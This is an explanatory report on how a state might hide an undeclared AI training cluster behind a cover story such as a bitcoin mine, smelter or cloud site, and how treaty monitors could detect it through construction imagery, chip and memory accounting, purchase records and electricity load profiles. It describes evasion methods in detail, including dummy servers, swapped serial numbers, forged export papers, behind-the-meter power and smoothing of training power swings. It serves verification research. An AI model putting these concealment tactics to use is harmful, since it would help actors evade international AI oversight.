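# Disguising AI Training Compute as Cryptocurrency Mining, Commercial Cloud or Industrial Load

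## What is a disguised training cluster, and who would look for it?

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can train one model together. A disguised training cluster is one whose owner presents it as something else. The idea comes from work on international agreements about AI. If states agreed to limit the training of powerful models, a state that meant to break the agreement would need a training cluster. A cluster of useful size needs a large building and a large electricity supply, which are hard to hide, so its owner might do better to leave the building in view and lie about its use.

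A site that draws 150 megawatts from the grid, roughly what 140,000 American homes use, would not stand out if its owner declared it as a bitcoin mine. Such mines are sheds full of specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses to try to win newly issued bitcoin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2024 US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The mines average 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500. But 150 megawatts would also run about as much AI computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in September 2024, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites. A foreign government would therefore want to know whether the site was a bitcoin mine or an AI data centre.

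### The parts of a cluster

The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the "H100-equivalent" (H100e), a chip's peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second. Each server typically holds eight chips, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies, and the servers stand in racks.

Training one model on thousands of chips means splitting the work among them and having them constantly exchange partial results. This requires a very fast back-end network, separate from the slower front-end network that connects servers to storage, users and the internet. The back-end network is bulky. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a reference design for 8,192 chips in which 256 "leaf" switches, the first layer above the servers, connect to 36 "spine"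 switches in racks of their own. Copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 metres, and the optical links that serve the leaf layer reach about 50 metres, so the racks have to stand close together.

Around all this come a substation, transformers and a cooling plant, since practically every watt that goes into a chip comes out as heat.

A training cluster also needs hands-on maintenance. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many repairs in such clusters are simple manual jobs, such as unplugging and reconnecting an optical connector or wiping dust off a fibre. A failed link can stop the whole training run, whereas the other machines at a bitcoin mine keep working when one fails. So the two kinds of site ought to differ in their staff and spare parts as well as in their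 machines.

### From chips to megawatts

A working cluster of 100,000 H100s draws far more than the 70 megawatts used by the chips alone, at about 700 watts each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from the power rating of a complete server and estimate about 130 megawatts. Teague and colleagues also count the switches and estimate about 150 megawatts, or up to 200 for denser, newer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts. The estimates differ mostly in what they include, and none includes the cooling plant.

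A monitor has to check whether a data centre's quoted power figure includes cooling. "IT power" covers only the computing equipment, while total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calculates total facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Dividing our site's 150 megawatts by those factors leaves between 107 and 125 megawatts for computing, enough to run 71,000 to 83,000 H100s at Teague and colleagues' rate of 1.5 kilowatts a chip.

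But few people would build with H100s now. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. The table below compares real sites of similar size to show how much the choice of chip matters. Its first three columns come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for October and November 2026, and the last two are calculated by division.

| Site and main chip | IT power | Computing power | Watts per H100e | What the 150 MW site would hold at that rate |
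|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger (Ascend 910C) | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 2,100 | 51,000–60,000 H100e |
| Meta Aiken (Nvidia B300) | 129 MW | 147,000 H100e | 880 | 122,000–142,000 H100e |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner (Google TPU v7) | 210 MW | 293,000 H100e | 720 | 150,000–174,000 H100e |

A monitor who had measured the site's electricity perfectly would therefore still be unsure of its computing power by a factor of three, unless something else gave away the type of chip. (The figures in the table are estimates too. Epoch AI reckons that its IT power numbers fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.)

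This is a modest cluster by the standards of late 2026. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.475 million H100e. The supposed bitcoin mine would draw a tenth of that power or less. But 100,000 H100e running at a third of peak speed would perform 10^25 operations in about three and a half days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives 10^25 operations as the approximate size of the largest training runs of 2024. The limits in published treaty proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and this cluster could pass the lowest in under a day and the highest in about a year.

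### What an agreement would forbid, and the two tasks of checking it

Wasil and colleagues expect an agreement to create two kinds of violation, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A data centre might be unauthorised because it is too large, too well networked or in the wrong place, while an unauthorised training run could happen in a legal data centre. Agreements might also contain gentler rules, such as compulsory safety tests before a model is widely used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that checking these rules is similar, because in each case someone has to establish which models, data and code a state has used on a large scale before anyone can run the right tests on them.

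Monitors therefore have two jobs. The first is to check whether the training a state declared happened as reported and obeyed the rules. The second is to make sure that the declaration leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues divide the second job into looking for unreported uses of known clusters (their subgoal 2.A) and looking for clusters the state has not reported (subgoal 2.B). The bitcoin mine belongs to 2.B. AI chips that a state uses but has not reported to the monitors are called undeclared compute, or "dark compute" in some of the literature.

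The split follows nuclear practice. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors check those declarations on site, while the search for secret facilities is a separate effort. The International Atomic Energy Agency does the checking in that case, but a rival government could also do it, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Some governments would search even without a treaty because, as Teague and colleagues point out, a state that hopes to deter a rival's AI programme has to know where the rival's chips are.

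Finding undeclared sites matters because a state that wants to cheat will pick whichever route is least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a verification scheme as about as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this part is the search for hidden capacity, which becomes unworkable before the monitoring of known sites or newly made chips does as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. If they are right, the scheme ends up covering only the chips that states choose to disclose.

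Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the chips more than the buildings. This would help a great deal, but Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had already moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China in breach of American export controls. Public knowledge of the buildings is also incomplete. In September 2026, the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is probably in sites that are not hidden but have not yet been mapped, and a monitor would still have to sort through them all.

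### Three kinds of access

A state can observe another without its permission and without entering its territory, using satellites and other methods that diplomats call national technical means. These are good at finding large sites. According to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), facilities with more than 10,000 H100e usually have a large footprint and visible substations, and even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power.

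If a smelter's power line looks like a cluster's, a monitor can learn from the line that something big is there, but very little about what it is. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They think it may be hard to tell even data centres from other industrial buildings this way, with cooling equipment perhaps the best clue.

Inspection is much more decisive. The draft treaty describes the racks and cooling equipment inside a large data centre as extremely obvious, and an inspector who entered the supposed bitcoin mine could probably recognise AI servers and the thick bundles of optical cable between them on sight. Getting inspectors inside is harder, but Wasil and colleagues list precedents. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention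 allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. Since inspections are scarce and politically difficult, a disguise works if the site never looks suspicious enough to justify one. Refusing an inspection is a poor fallback, because an agreement can treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues note is done in nuclear non-proliferation.

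The third kind of access is through records: customs data, bank transfers, building permits, company accounts and electricity data. Wasil and colleagues group several of these with national technical means, because a state can often obtain them on its own, if necessary by spying. An agreement could also require its members to share some of them. According to the draft treaty, electricity data would be among the easier kinds to share because it is generally less sensitive than other intelligence. Unlike a satellite image, records can cover months or years. They also let a monitor check whether an owner used what the claimed activity should have required. Wasil and colleagues mention that economists have done something similar with whole countries, comparing China's reported growth with its energy use and suspecting that the growth figures were too high.

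Insiders can add to any of these. A cluster needs people to install the switches and respond to those interruptions every three hours, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

### Three forms of deception

A state with an undeclared cluster might try to hide the site from the monitor, or leave it in plain view and misdescribe it, as with the bitcoin mine. A state might also declare an AI data centre accurately, including the number of chips, but misdescribe the work done there, for instance by reporting a forbidden training run as routine service to customers.

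Outside observation reveals very little about the last of these. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of what a state is doing, such as its investment in computing or power, but not the details of its computations. Checking those details requires cooperation and equipment inside the data centre. Satellite images or customs checks could, at least in principle, expose a hidden or misdescribed site.

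Misdescription depends on a cover story, a false account of what a site is for. A cover story is hard to keep up because it has to fit many signatures at once. A signature is any physical or documentary trace that lets people recognise a kind of activity. A 150-megawatt bitcoin mine should have the buildings and cooling of a mine, receive deliveries of mining machines, and use electricity the way miners do. It should also earn bitcoin, and somebody should be able to say where the bitcoin went. An owner can get most of this right and still be caught by the part that is wrong. But real mines vary a good deal, so one odd feature proves little.

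Four covers seem plausible enough to be worth testing:

- a bitcoin mine;
- a factory that needs a great deal of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, a hydrogen plant or a steelworks;
- an ordinary commercial cloud data centre;
- an underground or underwater installation, where rock or sea hides the equipment but the owner still has to account for the digging or the ships.

A cloud data centre can fall into more than one category, depending on what its owner declares. If the owner declares the building but not a hall of AI chips inside it, the monitor is looking for an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues list clusters hidden within known AI data centres under a separate heading. If the owner also declares the chips and lies only about the jobs they run, the monitor is looking for misdescribed work.

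Nobody has publicly documented a disguised cluster of frontier size. That may be because none exists, since no agreement forbids such clusters and their owners have little reason to hide them. Opinions about how well a disguise would work therefore rest on estimates of ordinary sites, arithmetic like the sums above, and judgement. Teague and colleagues, for example, conclude that presenting a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting one underground or under the sea, because the deliveries and staff would attract no attention. But they make this comparison in passing, and their calculations are about the sea. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide but that a hidden one cannot be ruled out, and they say their analysis has not investigated active concealment enough.

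## What do construction and chip deliveries reveal?

Before a cluster can start training, someone has to construct a building or clear out an old one, then fill it with chips. Satellites can track the construction quite closely, but the chips pass through warehouses and customs, where monitors depend mostly on paperwork and on people willing to check it.

### From bare ground to first operation

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* divides construction into eight stages visible from above: site clearing, planning of the main hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, installation of the cooling plant and substation, and commissioning. The early stages are easy to see in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, where each pixel covers ten metres of ground. Epoch AI says that low-resolution images of this kind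 arrive about every three days, weather permitting. But cleared land and new roofs look much the same for a warehouse, a mine or a data centre. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna was preparing a 100-megawatt data centre, a May 2024 image showed two fenced yards and some white storage units near a power station. Khazna announced the project five months later, and until then nothing in the image pointed to a data centre.

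The foundations can be more useful, because the floor of the hall is visible from above until the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst might estimate the number of planned rack rows from it. That requires a sharp image taken during the right few weeks, and sharp images are sporadic unless someone pays a satellite company to take them.

The last stages reveal the most about what a site is for. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a combination of three features to tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup diesel generators along its sides, and a substation nearby. Any of these can be missing or hard to see at a real AI data centre. Amazon's standard halls can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Chinese builders often put a roof over the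 substation, though the cables still come out of it. The largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

Even so, a visible substation gives a fair idea of how much power a site could take. At xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, the local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists measured a third substation of about the same size and inferred that it would supply another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later announcement. The number and size of the cooling units give a second rough measure. Fences and vehicles are much less informative. Parked cars suggest that staff are on site, and a truck carrying servers looks like any other truck.

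The best dated public example of the whole sequence is in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it through seven sharp images and other records:

| Date | What an analyst could see | Estimated computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing in three zones | None |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 complete except for several cooling towers | None |
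| 11 June 2025 | Coloured streaks on some of Building 1's cooling fans, a sign that they were turning | 19,000 H100e |
| 5 March 2026 | Water vapour over Building 1's towers; a crane still above Building 4 | 19,000 H100e |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4's fans turning and cars parked in front | 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5's fans turning | 81,000 H100e |

(The streaks appear because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves a coloured smear.)

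Huawei took twenty months to get from bare ground to the first working building, and fourteen more to reach a cluster somewhat smaller than the one our 150-megawatt "bitcoin mine" could hold, so a monitor would have had a long warning. But Building 4 stood nearly finished for over a year before its fans started running, and the images don't show whether Huawei was waiting for cooling towers, chips or something else. Epoch AI estimated the figures in the last column from the cooling plant, company statements and the chips Huawei had available, not from seeing any chips. It left the north zone out of its AI estimate because the cooling there was too small for AI work, which is encouraging for monitors who have to identify one AI hall on a mixed campus.

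Horinger was also easy to find, since the land clearing began after an official ceremony. Epoch AI usually starts from an announcement, news story or rumour and uses images to confirm it. Sometimes a rough location is enough. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked for cleared land there and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could reliably find data centres from images alone without knowing where to look, because the buildings are too generic. With continued searching, though, Epoch AI's database grew from covering about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, to 46% by 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI expects to miss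 obscure sites, especially those below 100 megawatts.

### Old buildings and false permits

A disguised cluster can be built in an existing building. xAI built Colossus 1, a 300-megawatt site, inside a closed Electrolux factory in 122 days, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. The former Foxconn plant at Lordstown, Ohio, which OpenAI plans to use, already has a substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. In a converted building, the land clearing, foundations and roof are years old, and the power line may be too, so only the cooling plant and generators are new.

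This matters because a working mine or smelter is the kind of site a state might convert. A monitor who expected Horinger's twenty months of warning might get four months. Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between the completion of a roof and first operation, while the interior is fitted out and the racks and network are installed. In a conversion, nearly all of the monitor's warning time falls within that period, when the work is indoors.

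Permits help with both new and converted buildings. In the United States, an owner normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application may list each generator's capacity and include blueprints. But permits record what an owner has asked to do, which can differ from what is on site. In Memphis, the authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. At xAI's site across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, campaigners suing the company in April 2026 believed it had 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, an energy data company, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

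In these cases, a company moved faster than its regulator. In a treaty violation, the regulator would be on the violator's side, and its permits would contain the cover story. The permits would still be worth collecting, because they commit the owner to details that satellite images can disprove. Khazna's press release of 21 April 2025 described the steel structures at Ajman as complete, but a picture taken on 3 April showed unfinished foundations.

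### Counting chips instead of buildings

Nearly every step of construction has an innocent explanation. A miner needs sheds, transformers and fans, and a smelter needs a big power line. Neither has any use for AI chips. Bitcoin mining runs on specialized chips that can do nothing else, so the owner of a supposed mine could not plausibly explain buying ten thousand AI servers. A cloud firm could, so the useful check there is whether the number it bought matches the number it declared.

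Scher and Thiergart give two further reasons for tracking the chips. First, a monitor might have to worry about small sites. If a state can train one model across twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each, every site needs only about 6 megawatts, which is too little to stand out. Second, a monitor that tracked data centres' electricity use would waste effort, because over 80% of that electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote in 2024, but the chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

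In principle, monitors can calculate the largest number of chips that could be in a hidden cluster by subtracting the chips that inspectors have found and owners have scrapped from the number that factories have made. They can check the production figure in several places because an AI chip is an assembly of parts. One or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base that connects them with thousands of fine wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so dividing the number of suitable stacks sold by eight gives a ceiling on the number of Blackwells without relying on Nvidia's accounts. The output of logic dies and the capacity of packaging lines also set ceilings, and the number of chips made cannot exceed the lowest of the three.

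Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory available to the company: 430,000 chips using stockpiled South Korean memory and memory smuggled in during 2025, 240,000 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 80,000 using other smuggled memory, and 750,000 using a slower and more common type of memory. A monitor who counted only high-bandwidth memory, assuming that AI chips need it, would miss half of the estimated output.

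Sales records are good enough for estimating total chip sales but much worse for locating the chips. Epoch AI compiled its sales estimate from financial reports and analysts' figures, and had counted more than 15 million H100e worldwide by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In one financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore but shipped only 2% there, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The first buyer may not keep the chips, either. A CBS News investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

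Records of chip deliveries would have to be very exact to reveal a disguised site. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, and our supposed bitcoin mine, at around 130,000 H100e, would need about 0.6% of that. Tracking 99% of Nvidia's output would still leave 230,000 H100e unaccounted for in a year, nearly enough for two such sites.

### How many have gone missing so far

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip accounting. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many reached China anyway. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

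The estimate combines two methods. The first starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI's researchers added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100e. They discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. Their median guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, with a range from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

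The second method is based on the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and reporters have spoken to dozens of dealers. The researchers multiplied an estimated number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by an estimated volume for each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who import chips without a dealer, they got a median of 700,000 H100e.

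The closeness of the two estimates is reassuring, but perhaps less than it seems, because both rely on some of the same journalism and can count the same chips. The combined range is narrower partly because the researchers averaged the two sets of simulated results, as they acknowledge. Other estimates are lower but compatible. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, but it built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose model of the dealers also inspired Epoch AI's. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that nobody detects, and more simulation will not reduce that uncertainty.

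Many of the chips were sold in small lots, with one dealer describing orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and would be slow to gather into one building. But two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves servers made by Supermicro, an American manufacturer, and Epoch AI puts it at about 141,000 H100e if every server in it reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and about 111,000 H100e. Either would nearly fill our 150-megawatt site. Authorities and reporters found both cases, which supports chip accounting, but they found them late. The alleged Supermicro purchases took place in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100e could have completed one of 2024's largest training runs within days of starting up.

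### Why somebody has to look at the servers

The Megaspeed case came to light through a comparison of the company's chip imports with the equipment at its sites. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Import records alone would not have shown this gap of about 50,000 chips, which may have an innocent explanation.

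Paper checks are also easy to defeat. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that smugglers who heard of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines, so that every server on the list appeared to be in place. CSIS describes this practice in its account of smuggling networks.

The Supermicro indictment alleges the same trick on a larger scale. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own business, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The defendants, who are presumed innocent, allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking dummy servers before the manufacturer's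 audit in August 2025. They also say surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing for a later US Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies.

An inspector who switched the dummies on would have caught this at once, but a single visit may still not be enough. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays another report by The Information that dealers let Nvidia or its partners install and test servers in Southeast Asian data centres, then took them apart and reassembled them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers". If the report is right, the inspections showed only where the chips were that day. Nvidia is developing a feature to track the location of its newer chips, which would help. Scher and Thiergart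 point out that any such scheme is vulnerable if a state extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, because the state could then make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Sellers can forge paperwork as well as buyers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that Taiwan has indicted nine people over forged export documents, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that in October 2026 American prosecutors charged a Californian company owner with using false paperwork and third countries to send China more than $300 million worth of servers. A monitor therefore needs records from companies that have no reason to tell the same lie, such as a memory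 maker and a shipping line, and a final physical count of the hardware.

### Home-made chips and old stock

All these cases involve chips that China had to buy abroad. Nvidia audits and American customs records would not help with Horinger. A state that makes its own chips can keep its factory records secret unless an agreement gives others access, so outsiders can only estimate its output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but thinks the share could be as high as 6%. If the whole difference came from higher Huawei production, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100e more than expected, enough for nearly four of our disguised sites.

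For now the gap is smaller than it looks, because Huawei has depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean firms, and those suppliers have records too. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled many of these parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out during 2026. Memory supply would then limit Huawei's production for a few years. But as Chinese memory factories expand, foreign suppliers' records will cover a shrinking share of Huawei's output.

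Chips that a state already owns when an agreement begins are a problem for every country. Scher and Thiergart would start with a declaration and physical inspections, then monitor the declared chips. If a state leaves some chips out of that declaration, later production records won't reveal the omission, because those chips were made before monitoring began. The number of chips to check is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. It expects Nvidia alone to ship roughly another 22 million in 2026. Old chips lose value as newer ones do more work per watt, but this takes years.

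### What else the owner has to buy

Where chip records fail, other orders may reveal a site's real use. They are stronger evidence if the business named in the cover story would not place them. The table below is a judgement based on what each business needs, and individual firms will differ.

| Purchase | Bitcoin miner | Cloud firm | Smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | No | Yes | No |
| Optical transceivers in very large numbers | No | Yes, above all for AI halls | No |
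| Liquid cooling for computer racks | Some | Increasingly | No |
| Rows of backup generators | Rarely | Yes | A few, for emergencies |
| Large transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Large transformers show that a big project is coming and roughly how much power it will take, but they are consistent with every cover story. Liquid cooling is moderate evidence of AI computing. Many of the newest AI chips require it, but some H100s are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could hide the difference in cooling equipment fairly easily.

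Optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light for fibre links, look more promising. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes a Huawei system that uses 6,912 optical modules to join 384 Ascend chips, or 18 per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 180,000 modules. Designs that use copper for more of the short links would need fewer, but even a tenth as many would be an odd order for a mine, which only has to send its machines small amounts of data and collect their guesses. A state with its own transceiver industry could keep such orders out of foreign companies' records, just as it could with chips.

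Payments for the equipment are another trace. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Our site, with 107 to 125 megawatts left for computing after cooling, would need roughly $3 billion of servers and networking, many times what a miner would spend on machines for the same load.

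## Does AI training draw electricity differently from mining and heavy industry?

AI training makes a site's electricity use rise and fall in a fast, regular rhythm that bitcoin mines and most heavy industry do not have. However, owners can smooth out this rhythm, and some now do so for reasons unrelated to hiding. A monitor can use a site's total electricity use to estimate roughly how big a hidden cluster could be, and can sometimes tell what the site is doing from its load profile, meaning how the use varies over time.

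### How much electricity the site uses

The capacity of the power line and substation limits a site's demand, and the layout of the connection can help an analyst estimate that demand more closely. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's data centres, lets customers of up to 100 megawatts connect to a transmission line with simple switches. Larger customers need a ring of circuit breakers, and no substation may serve more than 300 megawatts. An analyst who saw such a ring beside a supposed bitcoin mine in Dominion's area could infer that the owner had asked for between 100 and 300 megawatts. Other utilities have different rules, and an owner may have built more capacity than the site uses.

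NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes Dominion's rules in a 2025 white paper, *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*. Eubanks (2025) attached the paper to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, which is evidence for Missouri's utility regulator.

Our 150-megawatt site would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours if it ran all year. That is about 0.013% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China uses annually, far less than the country loses in its power lines. In Iceland, which uses about 20 terawatt-hours a year, it would be more than 6%. National electricity accounts could therefore expose a single cluster only in a small country. A utility's records for one substation are much more useful, especially if the monitor can compare them with the bitcoin the mine earned or the aluminium the smelter sold.

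An owner who generates power on site can keep much of this out of the utility's records. NERC's white paper warns that grid operators can see less of "behind-the-meter" loads, which take power directly from a generator next door. Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with the customers they deal with at Dominion in *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*.

Most generators need fuel. At 40% efficiency, a 150-megawatt gas plant burns about 850,000 cubic metres of gas a day, so it needs a pipeline and a supplier that keeps its own records. Diesel generators with the same output would need about 900,000 litres a day, or around 30 large tanker lorries. A site powered by a neighbouring hydroelectric dam would have no fuel deliveries to count.

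### Why training makes power swing

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* why power draw rises and falls during training. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then pool their results, and none can start the next step until the pooling is finished. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle while it waits. Because all the chips do this together, the dips in their power draw add up.

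In the recording that Choukse and colleagues analyse, most of the variation in power draw falls between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. These frequencies depend on the model and the size of the job.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a calculated power swing of 66.7 megawatts at the grid connection for 100,000 H100s, based on 600 watts a chip plus losses in the power supply. That is nearly half of the 150 megawatts that Teague and colleagues estimate for the whole cluster. The figure is probably near the upper end, because almost every chip would have to drop close to idle at once. Engineers can make the dips shallower by overlapping some of the communication with the computing.

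NERC's white paper includes a recording of power demand from a 50-megawatt block of a larger AI training centre as a run began. At its fastest, demand changed by almost half of the block's full load in a quarter of a second, and it kept spiking up and down throughout the run.

Dominion's engineers used long recordings to trace power swings at a data centre's substation to cycling in the load itself (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026, *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*). The swings had first looked like a sign of an unstable grid because they were noticed after a local line outage. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, gives the frequency as about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. This is encouraging for monitors, although the engineers already knew that they were looking at a data centre.

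Training also causes slower changes in power demand. Power drops when the chips pause from time to time to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which the run can restart after a failure. It also drops when a run fails and climbs again when it resumes. Meta warned in its 2024 account of training Llama 3 that tens of thousands of chips pausing together could shift a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. The interruptions to that run would have caused nearly eight such drops a day. According to NERC's white paper, demand at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis changes by 35 to 70 megawatts or more within a minute as training starts and stops.

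Monitors don't yet have a good library of these profiles. One participant in a question-and-answer document from NASPI (2026), a North American group that works on grid sensors, says that very few public recordings come from real facilities rather than test rigs. Such a library would also go out of date as chips and training methods changed.

### How the other loads behave

The table compares how AI training draws electricity with how the activities a cover story might name do. It draws on NERC's descriptions of AI, mining and arc furnaces, and on general knowledge of the other industries. The last column is a judgement based on how each business works.

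| Activity | Over seconds | Over hours | Over seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training, without smoothing | Large, regular swings | High for days or weeks, with sudden drops for checkpoints and failures | Little change apart from cooling |
| AI inference (running a finished model for users) | Small, irregular changes that mostly cancel out | Rises and falls with users' activity | Little change apart from cooling |
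| Bitcoin mining | Flat | Flat, with deliberate shutdowns when power is dear | More shutdowns when the grid is under strain |
| Aluminium potline (a row of cells that make the metal) | Almost flat | Flat, because a power cut of several hours can freeze the metal and ruin cells | Almost flat |
| Electric arc furnace | Violent and irregular | Batches of about an hour with pauses between them | Follows steel orders |
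| Electrolyser (makes hydrogen from water) | Smooth, but adjustable | Flat, or higher when power is cheap | May follow wind, sun and prices |

An arc furnace's power draw is the closest match to that of unsmoothed AI training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centres to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that NERC's alert of May 2026 named these two loads as the most likely to force oscillations on the grid.

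Still, a good recording should distinguish an arc furnace from a training run. The furnace's demand changes at random because its arc moves erratically as the scrap melts, whereas a training run repeats the same steps at regular intervals. Furnaces also distort the current in a distinctive way. In NERC's example, the strongest distortion is at twice the grid's frequency and amounts to 8.9% of the main current. Data centres distort the current too, but their owners can filter out much of the distortion.

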